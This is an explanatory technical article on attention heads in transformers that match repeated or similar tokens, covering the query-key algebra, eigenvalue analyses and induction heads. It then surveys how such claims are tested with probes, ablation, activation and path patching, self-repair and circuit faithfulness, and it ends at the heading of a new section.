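# Attention heads that detect similar elements in transformers: the mechanisms found and how they are tested

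## How an attention head can match two items

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its characteristic part is the attention head, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some heads attend from one item to another because the two are the same or alike, such as a word and its earlier occurrence, or two numbers in a list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside trained networks, have reported such heads in many models and under many names. Here, "matching head" refers to all of them. A head's ability to match items follows from one short formula.

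### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. A space usually belongs to the token that follows it, so the same word can have different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of " Ralph", which can be one token in the middle of a sentence, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph".

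The model converts each token into a vector called its embedding, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes each layer as two additions. First, the attention heads add information from the current and earlier positions. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that processes each position separately, adds the result of a nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

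GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Heads are usually labeled layer.head, with both numbers counted from zero, so 0.5 is head 5 of the first layer.

### The attention score

Take a position *i* that is doing the reading and a position *j* that it could read from, with residual stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key, scaled down by the square root of their length $d$, is the attention score:

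$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Mathematicians call this a bilinear form: a fixed matrix sits between two vectors, and the score is linear in each. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, the attention pattern:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The sum covers only the current position and earlier ones, since the model has no access to later tokens. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Because the weights must sum to one, a head must still attend to something when it finds no match. Elhage's group found that heads often place this weight on a default token, where the vector they would move is small.

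The head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at position *i*, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are two further matrices. Elhage and colleagues divide the head into a QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it writes once it attends. They justify the split with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to record its attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers and normalisation is ignored, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

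The split between the QK and OV circuits causes visible errors in a model. A head that raises the odds of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the odds of "keep … in bay", because the QK circuit handles the pair "keep" and "in", the OV circuit handles "keep" and "bay", and neither has access to all three words. In a matching head, only the QK circuit detects that two items are the same. The OV circuit determines whether the head then copies the matched item, marks it as a repeat or lowers its logit, so two heads with identical attention patterns can have opposite effects.

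### How W_QK sets the matching rule

If $W_{QK}$ is a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the attention score is proportional to the dot product of the two residual vectors. For vectors of similar length, the score is highest when they point in the same direction, so items attend to similar items. A negative multiple reverses this, giving identical vectors the lowest score and making items attend to dissimilar ones. If $W_{QK}$ is a rotation, the score is highest when the rotated key-side vector lines up with the query-side vector, so an item can attend to a related item rather than an identical one. For example, if the months were evenly spaced around a circle, a rotation of one-twelfth of a turn would make each month attend to a neighbouring month.

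No real head's query-key matrix can be the identity over the whole residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, queries and keys have 64 dimensions while the stream has 768, so a head compares only a small part of the information at two positions. It treats two items as the same if they match in that part.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention head on a task that consisted only of matching queries to keys. Each item had two hidden properties, which were encoded with different random matrices for queries and keys, so a matching pair shared properties but had no reason to share a direction. The head reached 99% accuracy in most settings, and its weights mapped matching queries and keys into the same clusters. When the researchers swapped the coordinates for both properties between two keys, all the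 attention moved from the original item to the other, while swaps in random subspaces of equal size moved much less. A head can therefore match two items even if their raw vectors don't resemble each other. When the head had too few dimensions for both properties, it encoded them in shared dimensions and they began to interfere, so a small head can mix up the properties it compares.

### What the eigenvalues indicate

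An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the direction flips. Roughly, when two items agree along an eigenvector of $W_{QK}$, they attend to each other more if the eigenvalue is positive and less if it is negative. Complex eigenvalues correspond to rotation. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ in a plane has eigenvalues with real part $\cos\theta$, which is also the cosine similarity between a vector and its rotated copy, so a quarter turn gives zero.

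Elhage's group first used eigenvalues on OV circuits, where positive ones suggest copying, and then carried the idea over to QK circuits, where they suggest matching. Anthropic researchers have since read eigenvalue signs in heads of a far larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A common summary is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports −0.06 for one head of a small one-layer model and −0.65 for the other, and interprets them as neutral and inhibitory. "Inhibitory" needs care, since the weights still sum to one: such a head moves attention off some items and onto others.

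The summary works because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal. In a table of scores between every pair of tokens, the diagonal holds each token's score with its own copy, so a positive sum means that tokens match themselves on average, though individual tokens may not. For example, the two-token table with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the first token scores −1 with itself. Elhage and colleagues give the same warning and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence, but not proof.

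Counting signs can mislead in another way. Any $W_{QK}$ splits into a symmetric part, which gives the same score whichever item does the reading, and an antisymmetric part, which reverses sign when the items trade places. An item's score with its own copy comes entirely from the symmetric part. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined all 9,512 heads of fourteen models and found that in every one the symmetric part had exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. This is algebra and has nothing to do with language. When an item meets its own copy, the score is a sum of products of one query number $a$ and one key number $b$, and every product can be rewritten as

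$$ab = \tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2$$

which supplies one positive square and one negative. With 64 products there are 64 of each, barring rare degenerate cases.

Training shapes their sizes instead. Based on these sizes, O'Desky classed 57.4% of the heads as leaning positive, 14.1% as leaning negative and 28.5% as close to balanced. The shares vary considerably between models. In GPT-2 Small, 36.8% of heads lean positive, 29.2% lean negative and 34.0% are close to balanced, while in one model of Meta's OPT family only 0.3% lean negative. A lean toward attraction is common, but O'Desky cautions that such measures do not by themselves identify what a head computes.

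The relation a head detects can be symmetric, like "is the same as", or directional, like "comes after". *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) proves that training a model to fill gaps using the text on both sides favours symmetric matrices, while next-token training favours directional ones. But O'Desky found that in each of his next-token models, between 76% and 99% of the heads were more symmetric than random matrices would be.

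In *The self-hating attention head*, Migliarini found that in head 1.5 of GPT-2 Small, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse" but not to itself or to any other "cat", and that a token with no others of its kind attends to the start of the text. Attention scores peaked between tokens whose vectors had a similarity of about 0.95, just short of identical. A toy version of the head uses two numbers per word, one for category and one for identity, with eigenvalues of 1 and −1 respectively. The score is therefore the product of the two words' category numbers minus the product of their identity numbers. If "cat" is (2, 1), "dog" is (2, −1) and "red" is (−2, 1), then "cat" scores 4 + 1 = 5 with "dog", 4 − 1 = 3 with itself and −4 − 1 = −5 with "red".

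Migliarini attributed this head's avoidance of copies to negative eigenvalues, counting 33 among 64. O'Desky corrected the count: the symmetric part has 64 negative eigenvalues and 64 positive ones, and the 33 are those among the 64 largest. Every ordinary head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so their presence alone cannot explain why this one avoids copies. The effect depends on how large the eigenvalues are and how far the token vectors lie along the corresponding eigenvectors. Migliarini also multiplied the negative eigenvalues by 1.1, by 0 and by −0.5, and the scores of tokens with themselves rose as the factor fell, as the formula requires. Words of one category still attended to each other, a more informative result because it suggests that grouping and self-avoidance sit in partly separate directions.

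### "Cat dog cat"

For example, a head that matches only tokens might read the text "cat dog cat". At the third position, it might score 4 with the first "cat", 0 with "dog" and 4 with the third position itself, which the head can also read. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, the softmax divides 54.6, 1 and 54.6 by their total of 110.2. This gives weights of about 0.495, 0.009 and 0.495, so the head splits nearly all its attention between the earlier "cat" and the current one.

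This large margin depends on the text being short. With 98 unrelated tokens in place of the single "dog", the two copies would get only about 0.26 each.

Two heads in GPT-2 Small come close to the even split. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) gave the model 100 sentences in which a content word occurs twice, and measured the attention from the second occurrence to the first. It averaged 0.478 for head 0.1 and 0.452 for head 0.5. When a word had no earlier copy, the heads' attention from it to a random earlier position averaged less than 0.01. According to *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, which analyzes these heads' weights, head 0.5 spreads its attention roughly evenly over all copies of the current token, including the current one.

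When the head splits its attention evenly between two copies of a token, both contribute the same token information through the OV circuit, so their average is what the head would have written if the token had not occurred before. Only the position information differs. If a token stands at positions 200 and 500, the head writes the average of the two position vectors; without the repeat, it would write only the vector for 500. The same analysis found that an MLP neuron in the first layer, number 1168, can use this difference, with duplicates an average of 100 tokens away adding about 1.0 to its activation. The analysis did not test whether later layers use that neuron.

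Two positions that hold the same vector get equal scores whatever $W_{QK}$ is, because their keys are equal. To break the tie, the keys have to differ or the score has to depend directly on position. GPT-2 Small adds position vectors to the token embeddings, and *Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small (layer 0, part 1)* separates their effect from that of the tokens. In most first-layer heads, one position term rises steadily along the text and so favours recent tokens, which would give the current "cat" more weight than the earlier copy. Head 0.5 is an exception, with a term that favours the first position. Most newer models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which makes the matching rule itself vary with the distance between them. If position took 2 points off the score of the "cat" in third position in the example, the weights would become about 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12, and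 the head would mostly read the earlier copy.

### Composition

The other way to make the keys differ is for an earlier component to write something at only one of the two positions. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when a later head's query reads what an earlier head wrote, and K-composition when its key does. In V-composition, the later head's OV circuit passes the material on without changing the attention pattern.

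At its core, an induction head matches the current token with a copy of the previous token stored at an earlier position. In "cat dog cat", suppose a head in an earlier layer copies the previous token into each position. The second position then holds "dog" and a copy of "cat". If a later head computes its keys only from the copied tokens and its queries from the current token, the query at the third position matches only the key at the second. With scores of 0, 4 and 0, about 0.96 of the attention goes to "dog", the word that followed "cat" last time.

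Composition also changes which matrix one should inspect. The score now depends on

$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}\, x_{j-1}$$

where $W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head, and it is the product of the two matrices that has to behave like a matching matrix. $W_{QK}$ alone may look like nothing of the kind. To find composing pairs, Elhage's group compared the size of such products with the sizes of their factors. A software bug distorted the one diagram in which they presented the result: the corrected version kept the link to the previous-token head, but showed that two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. MLPs can prepare material as well. Head 1.5 needs the output of the first MLP, whereas replacing the output of the first attention layer with its average hardly affected it.

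### Senses of "similar"

What counts as alike depends on what earlier components have put into the stream, and researchers use the word for quite different relations.

| Sense | Example | What the head has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same token | "cat" and an earlier "cat" | The token embedding, or a copy of it |
| Same type | "cat" and "dog", or two numerals | A shared category |
| Same digit | The 6 in a computed sum and the 6 in a written answer | A digit's value, perhaps at a given place |
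| Fitting property | "grass" and "green" | Two different things that the head's matrix aligns |
| Near value | 41 and 43 | A position on a scale |
| Same role | The second items of two lists | A marker of role, whatever the item is |

The first two rows overlap in practice. Balogh replaced the repeated word with a synonym, such as "physician" for "doctor", and compared the attention it drew with that of an exact repeat. The ratio was 0.01 for head 0.5 and 0.08 for head 0.1, so both are close to strict token matchers. It was 0.29 for head 1.11, which suggests some sensitivity to meaning. Some of this response is probably loose matching, because head 1.11 also gave false matches for 63% of unrelated new words when the context held five distinct tokens, and for all of them at fifty. However, Balogh also found that false matches become rarer as the distance between two words' embeddings grows.

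A single observed link shows little about what an attention head matches. A head that attends from "cat" to "cat" might be matching the token, the category, or, if both are subjects, the grammatical role. Researchers can only tell which by testing prompts where the two words share some of these properties but not others.

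## How claims about a head are tested: attention patterns, probes, ablation and patching

Suppose a researcher claims that head 3.2 of a language model detects repeated tokens. The evidence comes from sentences such as "Anna and Peter walked to the lake. Anna handed the map to", which the model completes with "Peter". The model can rule out "Anna" if one of its components detects that the name occurs twice. For the claim to hold, head 3.2 must attend from the second "Anna" to the first because the two are the same, and later layers must use what the head writes at the second "Anna".

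### Attention patterns

The easiest check is to see where the head attends. Suppose that at the second "Anna" it puts 0.45 of its attention on the first. This fits the claim that the head detects similar elements, but the head may still have little effect on the model's output, because its OV circuit may write almost nothing or later layers may not use what it writes.

In practice, what a head attends to often differs from what the model uses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the 2019 studies that showed this. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little, while removing some tokens with low attention caused severe failures. Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT, an early Google language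 model with 144 heads, and found that those with the highest attention weights were not necessarily the most important. Attention patterns are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a head, but testing whether the model uses what the head attends to requires changing something inside the model.

### Probes and their controls

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For example, they could record the residual stream after head 3.2 at thousands of positions, label each position "repeat" or "new", and fit the weighted sum that best separates the two. If the probe labels 95% of fresh examples correctly, the activations contain information about repetition. This doesn't show that head 3.2 put the information there or that any later layer uses it. The probe may also have learned part of the task by itself.

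To measure that last effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Since the random tags have no linguistic content, the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second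 (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave better selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

For head 3.2, the bigger risk is that a probe relies on position, because tokens late in a text are more likely to repeat something. Random labels for each word would be a poor control, because the same word is sometimes new and sometimes a repeat, so memorising words helps little. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer, and early positions succeed more often. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. Measured by the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, the average margin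 was about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Control tasks also have a weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the way to tell what a representation encodes from what a probe can learn by itself. But in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot itself encode random labels. Each word has a fixed random tag, so a representation that identifies the word already contains much of what the probe needs.

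Repetition is a relation between two positions, and a linear probe on the pair cannot detect it in general. Such a probe gives the pair $(x, y)$ a score of the form $f(x) + g(y)$. For any two words A and B,

$$[f(A)+g(A)] + [f(B)+g(B)] = [f(A)+g(B)] + [f(B)+g(A)]$$

The two matching pairs always have the same total score as the two mismatched pairs, so no threshold can have both matching pairs above it and both mismatched pairs below it. A bilinear probe, $h_i^\top W h_j$, avoids this limit by multiplying the two activations. It also has the same form as an attention score.

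Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used probes of this kind on models that split an image into small patches, to predict whether two patches belonged to the same object. On DINOv2-Large the probe was 90.2% accurate, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It outperformed a linear probe and probes that first assigned each patch to a class or object and then compared the assignments. Removing the same-object signal from the activations also made the model perform worse, which is evidence that the model uses the signal, something a probe alone cannot show.

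Bilinear probes need controls too. When Hewitt and Liang trained one to find each word's grammatical parent, it scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on a random one. Researchers also fit the probe's $W$ themselves, so it may have little in common with any head's $W_{QK}$, and the probe can succeed with a formula that the model doesn't use. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) explains a relation between entities mainly as a fixed direction that the model adds to a vector, yet a bilinear probe identified related pairs with 81.1% accuracy.

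### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output and measures how much the model's performance drops. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. For example, head 3.2 might write a value of 6 along one direction at a repeated token and 2 at a new one.

Suppose a head outputs 6 when a prompt contains a repeat and 2 when it doesn't. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, a value this head never produces. This removes the signal about repetition, but also the constant part of the output, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. If half of the prompts contain a repeat, the average is 4. If they all do, the average is 6 and the ablation changes nothing. Resample ablation uses the head's output from another prompt, such as the 2 from a sentence without a repeat. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer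 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. A test of repeat detection therefore needs prompts with and without repeats.

Ablation can also remove only a head's matching. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces a head's attention weights with equal weights on all positions up to the current one. The head still moves information, but it no longer selects by content. This tests a claim about what a head matches more directly than deleting its whole output does.

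### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt here is the sentence about Anna and Peter. The corrupted prompt replaces the third name with a new one: "Anna and Peter walked to the lake. Maria handed the map to". The measure is the logit difference, the score for "Peter" minus the score for "Anna".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. Suppose the logit difference is 4.
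2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. No name repeats, so the model has no reason to prefer either, and the difference is 0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace head 3.2's output at the third name with the saved output from the clean run. The difference rises to 3.

The patch has restored

$$\frac{3-0}{4-0} = 75\%$$

of the effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the logit difference in this way. The shares of different heads need not add up to 100%, because one head may work through another.

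The logit difference ignores components that raise all names equally, which is usually an advantage. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that it can give partial credit to a patch that only damages the model. Suppose the corrupted prompt repeats "Peter" instead, so that the logit for "Anna" is 4 higher than the logit for "Peter" and the difference is −4. A patch that damages the model enough to erase this gap brings the difference to 0, halfway to the clean value of 4, and scores 50%. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the damage. Probabilities have other problems. The same increase of 2 in a logit can add one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, which left so little room for a decrease that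 the measure missed a head that works against the right answer.

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activations are necessary. The two tests can give different results for the same head. If heads 3.2 and 3.7 both detect repeats and the model needs only one of them, noising head 3.2 has no effect, while denoising it restores the answer. If the model needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising only one has no effect. When patching doesn't change the output, the patched head may therefore still contain relevant information, with the model missing a second piece. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, oversimplifies when it says that an unchanged output means the relevant information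 was somewhere else.

A head can also get a high denoising score without detecting the repeat itself. The saved output of head 3.2 comes from a run in which every earlier component had clean input, so head 3.2 could score 75% even if an earlier head detected the repeat and head 3.2 only passed the result on.

### What the corrupted prompt tests

A patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts, so each way of changing the sentence tests a different kind of similarity.

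| Change | First two names, then third | What it tests | Head that matches identical tokens | Head that matches any two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anna, Peter, Anna | | Attends to "Anna" | Attends to both names |
| Another name | Anna, Peter, Maria | Identity | Finds no match | Attends to both names |
| Another type of word | Anna, Peter, guides | Type | Finds no match | Finds no match |
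| The other name | Anna, Peter, Peter | Which name repeats | Attends to "Peter" | Attends to both names |
| First names in reverse order | Peter, Anna, Anna | Order | Attends to "Anna" in its new place | Attends to both names |

Only the comparison with "Maria" can separate the two rules, because "guides" changes the word's identity as well as its type. Reversing the order reveals a head that simply attends to whichever name comes first.

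Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 Small show that a changed prompt can easily fail to reveal the heads being tested for. They used sentences of this kind and replaced the third name with the other name from the first clause, as in the fourth row. The new sentence still contains a repeat, so a head that only signals "this token has occurred before" does the same thing in both runs. Patching found neither of the two heads that earlier work had identified as detectors of repeated names, whether the researchers measured probability or KL divergence, which is how far two sets of predictions differ. Patching with this replacement also missed most of the three heads that write the answer, but almost every variant found all three when the researchers changed the first two names instead.

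A corruption can also put the model into states that never occur in normal use. Zhang and Nanda tried adding random noise to the third name's embedding. Head 0.10 normally attends from the repeated name to its first occurrence and helps with the task, but under noise this pattern largely disappeared and the head appeared harmful in the test. The noise also affected later layers, where heads that normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name put 0.26 on it and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that usually direct their attention recovered a logit difference of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 when the corruption was a swap of names. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar words wherever possible.

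### Changing queries and keys

Testing a head's matching rule requires changing its queries or keys and observing the attention pattern. Patching the head's output doesn't test the rule, even with a well-chosen prompt, because the patch inserts the finished result and the head doesn't have to match anything in the patched run.

For head 3.2, a researcher could replace the key at the first "Anna" with the key from a sentence that has "Maria" there, leaving the values unchanged. If the head matches identical tokens, its attention to that position should fall from 0.45 to nearly zero. Then replacing the query at the second "Anna" with one for "Maria" should restore the attention. If the head just favours the word "Anna", its attention would stay low after this second replacement.

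Path patching can show which earlier components supply a head's matching information. Ordinary patching changes what all later components receive, whereas path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from another, so it can test a head's query, key and value inputs separately. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) applied it to the two induction heads of a small two-layer model. They kept only the routes that the simplest account of induction needs, with the key coming from a previous-token head, and fed all others with unrelated text. A score of 0% means the account does no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it gives the same loss as the full model on every example. The simple account scored 28.2%. Allowing other first-layer heads to pass on information about the same tokens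 raised the score to 48.6%. The score for the key barely improved, from about 53% to 56%, so the researchers concluded that the keys also use tokens further back.

A large model has so many connections that patching each one separately takes too long. Edge attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, it multiplies the change in *u*'s output by the slope of the measure *L* at *v*'s input:

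$$\Delta L \approx (a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}})\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}$$

This approximation treats the model as linear around the clean run, which can be badly wrong for a matching head. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the match scores 4 points more than the other. The softmax gives the match a weight of 0.982. If the corruption removes the 4-point difference, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.48. But the slope of the softmax at the clean point is 0.018, so the linear estimate is a drop of only 0.07. A head that puts more of its attention on the match will therefore seem to depend less on its keys.

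### Which features match

QK attribution takes an attention score apart directly. It relies on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, each a direction with a hopefully interpretable meaning. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both residual vectors in this way and multiply out the score. Leaving out scaling, this gives

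$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b q_a\, k_b\, (f_a^\top W_{QK} f_b) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $q_a$ is the strength of feature $f_a$ on the query side and $k_b$ the strength of $f_b$ on the key side. Suppose that in head 3.2 the feature "Anna" matched with itself contributes 4 and the feature "a name" matched with itself contributes 0.5. The first "Anna" then scores 4.5 and "Peter" scores 0.5. Both get the 0.5, so it cannot explain why the head prefers "Anna" to "Peter", though it helps explain why the head prefers names to other words.

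Real heads can combine several rules. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", Kamath's group found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which a query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for "token after 'Mary'". In the same heads, a query feature for names of aunts and uncles interacts with a key feature for the same thing. Combining the query feature from one pair with the key feature from the other contributes little.

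The method explains the scores but not the whole attention pattern, because the softmax makes attention to each position depend on the scores of the others, and a researcher still has to look for the important negative terms by hand. It also depends on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The researchers tested their explanations by changing features only where chosen heads compute their queries or keys. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", they removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys, and the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

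Two methods from 2026 work without autoencoders. The contrastive covariance method of Lee and colleagues pairs each query with keys that match it in one property and keys that do not. It averages the products of query and key numbers for each group and subtracts:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Whatever the groups have in common cancels, and the main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head encodes the property. In heads of Llama 3.1 8B that pick out list items of a requested category, each category, such as fruits or animals, took up a single direction. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the space of five categories moved attention from one category to another, but not all of it, so these heads must also use other information. The researcher has to name the property beforehand, so the method can confirm that a head matches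 categories but won't reveal a rule that nobody thought to test.

ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), starts from one head that attends to one position. It needs neither a property to test for nor a corrupted prompt. The method splits $W_{QK}$ into pairs of query and key directions, and splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and removes them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. Because the softmax is nonlinear, it adds up gradients along a path instead of using the gradient at a single point. On sentences like the one about Anna and Peter, the resulting circuits for Gemma-2 2B averaged 87 components, compared with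 688 for the method's predecessor.

The signals still have to be interpreted. A language model described each signal, and the signal passed if a judge accepted the description more often for the signal's strongest examples than for random text. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The removal test also measures only the effect on attention, so Franco's group had to ablate signals separately to check whether the model's answers depended on them, and they often did.

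### Illusions in subspace patching

Swapping only some directions of an activation can change the answer through a route the model does not use by itself, even when swapping the whole activation has no effect. Suppose head 3.2's output has two coordinates. The first is 1 at a repeated token and −1 at a new one, but no later component reads it. Later components read the second, which is 0 in both cases. Copying the whole output from the run with the repeated token into the run with the new one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which does not affect the answer. Copying only the part along the diagonal between the two coordinates changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the answer changes because later components read the second coordinate.

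*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It arises when a patch combines two directions, one that correlates with the property but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that can affect the output but normally doesn't vary. The paper argues that such directions probably exist in any large activation space. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that this definition can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the paper's practical examples to the way its experiments trained and evaluated their subspaces.

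The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the answer most. Contrastive covariance carries less of this risk because a key coordinate that never varies cancels out in the subtraction. In the example, researchers would also have found the problem by patching the whole output.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a head, other components often make up for part of the loss, as with the backup heads for repeated names in GPT-2 Small. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures this by comparing two numbers:

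$$\text{change in logit difference} \approx -\,\text{direct effect} + \text{self-repair}$$

If head 3.2 directly adds 2 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.6, self-repair has made up the other 1.4, or 70%. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the same share from an earlier study and note that the remaining 30% is usually still visible. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

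One explanation is that nothing switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components oppose the signal all the time, and that removing the signal merely releases this opposition. They had four models judge whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. They then weakened the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its opposite (λ = −1). If a component switched on as a backup, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

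$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the component works against the signal. Of 81 candidate directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the values in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidates for a connection with words about truth, and the line holds only within the normal range of the signal. They also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit just as well.

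Results from another group only partly fit this account. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The heads that normally suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so, as expected if they constantly counteract the retrieval heads. The contribution of the backup heads also rose. But when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads, those backup heads did not respond this way. Their response to full removal must therefore depend on more than the loss of direct input, perhaps on changes that reach them through other components.

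Holding other components fixed can limit self-repair during a test. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change 3% to 10% of all heads to get their effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

### Faithfulness

Researchers often claim that a head belongs to a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. To test this, they usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure its faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that remains. If the full model has a difference of 4 and the circuit alone has 3, faithfulness is 75%.

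Miller and colleagues found that such scores depend heavily on the ablation method. They list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which replacement value to use and at which token positions. Seven well-known studies each combined these choices differently. Some of the choices change what the test measures. If one runs the clean prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit, information about the repeat can reach the answer only through the circuit. If one runs the corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's components, the restored information can also travel through connections that the circuit leaves out. Both tests can produce a score of 75%, but only the first shows that the circuit's own connections are enough.

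Scores can also exceed 100%. Some heads consistently reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so a circuit that omits them may reach a difference of 5 when the full model's is 4. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence avoids the inflated score by penalising any departure from the full model's predictions, but it also counts many differences unrelated to the task.

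## Heads that find an earlier occurrence and copy what followed

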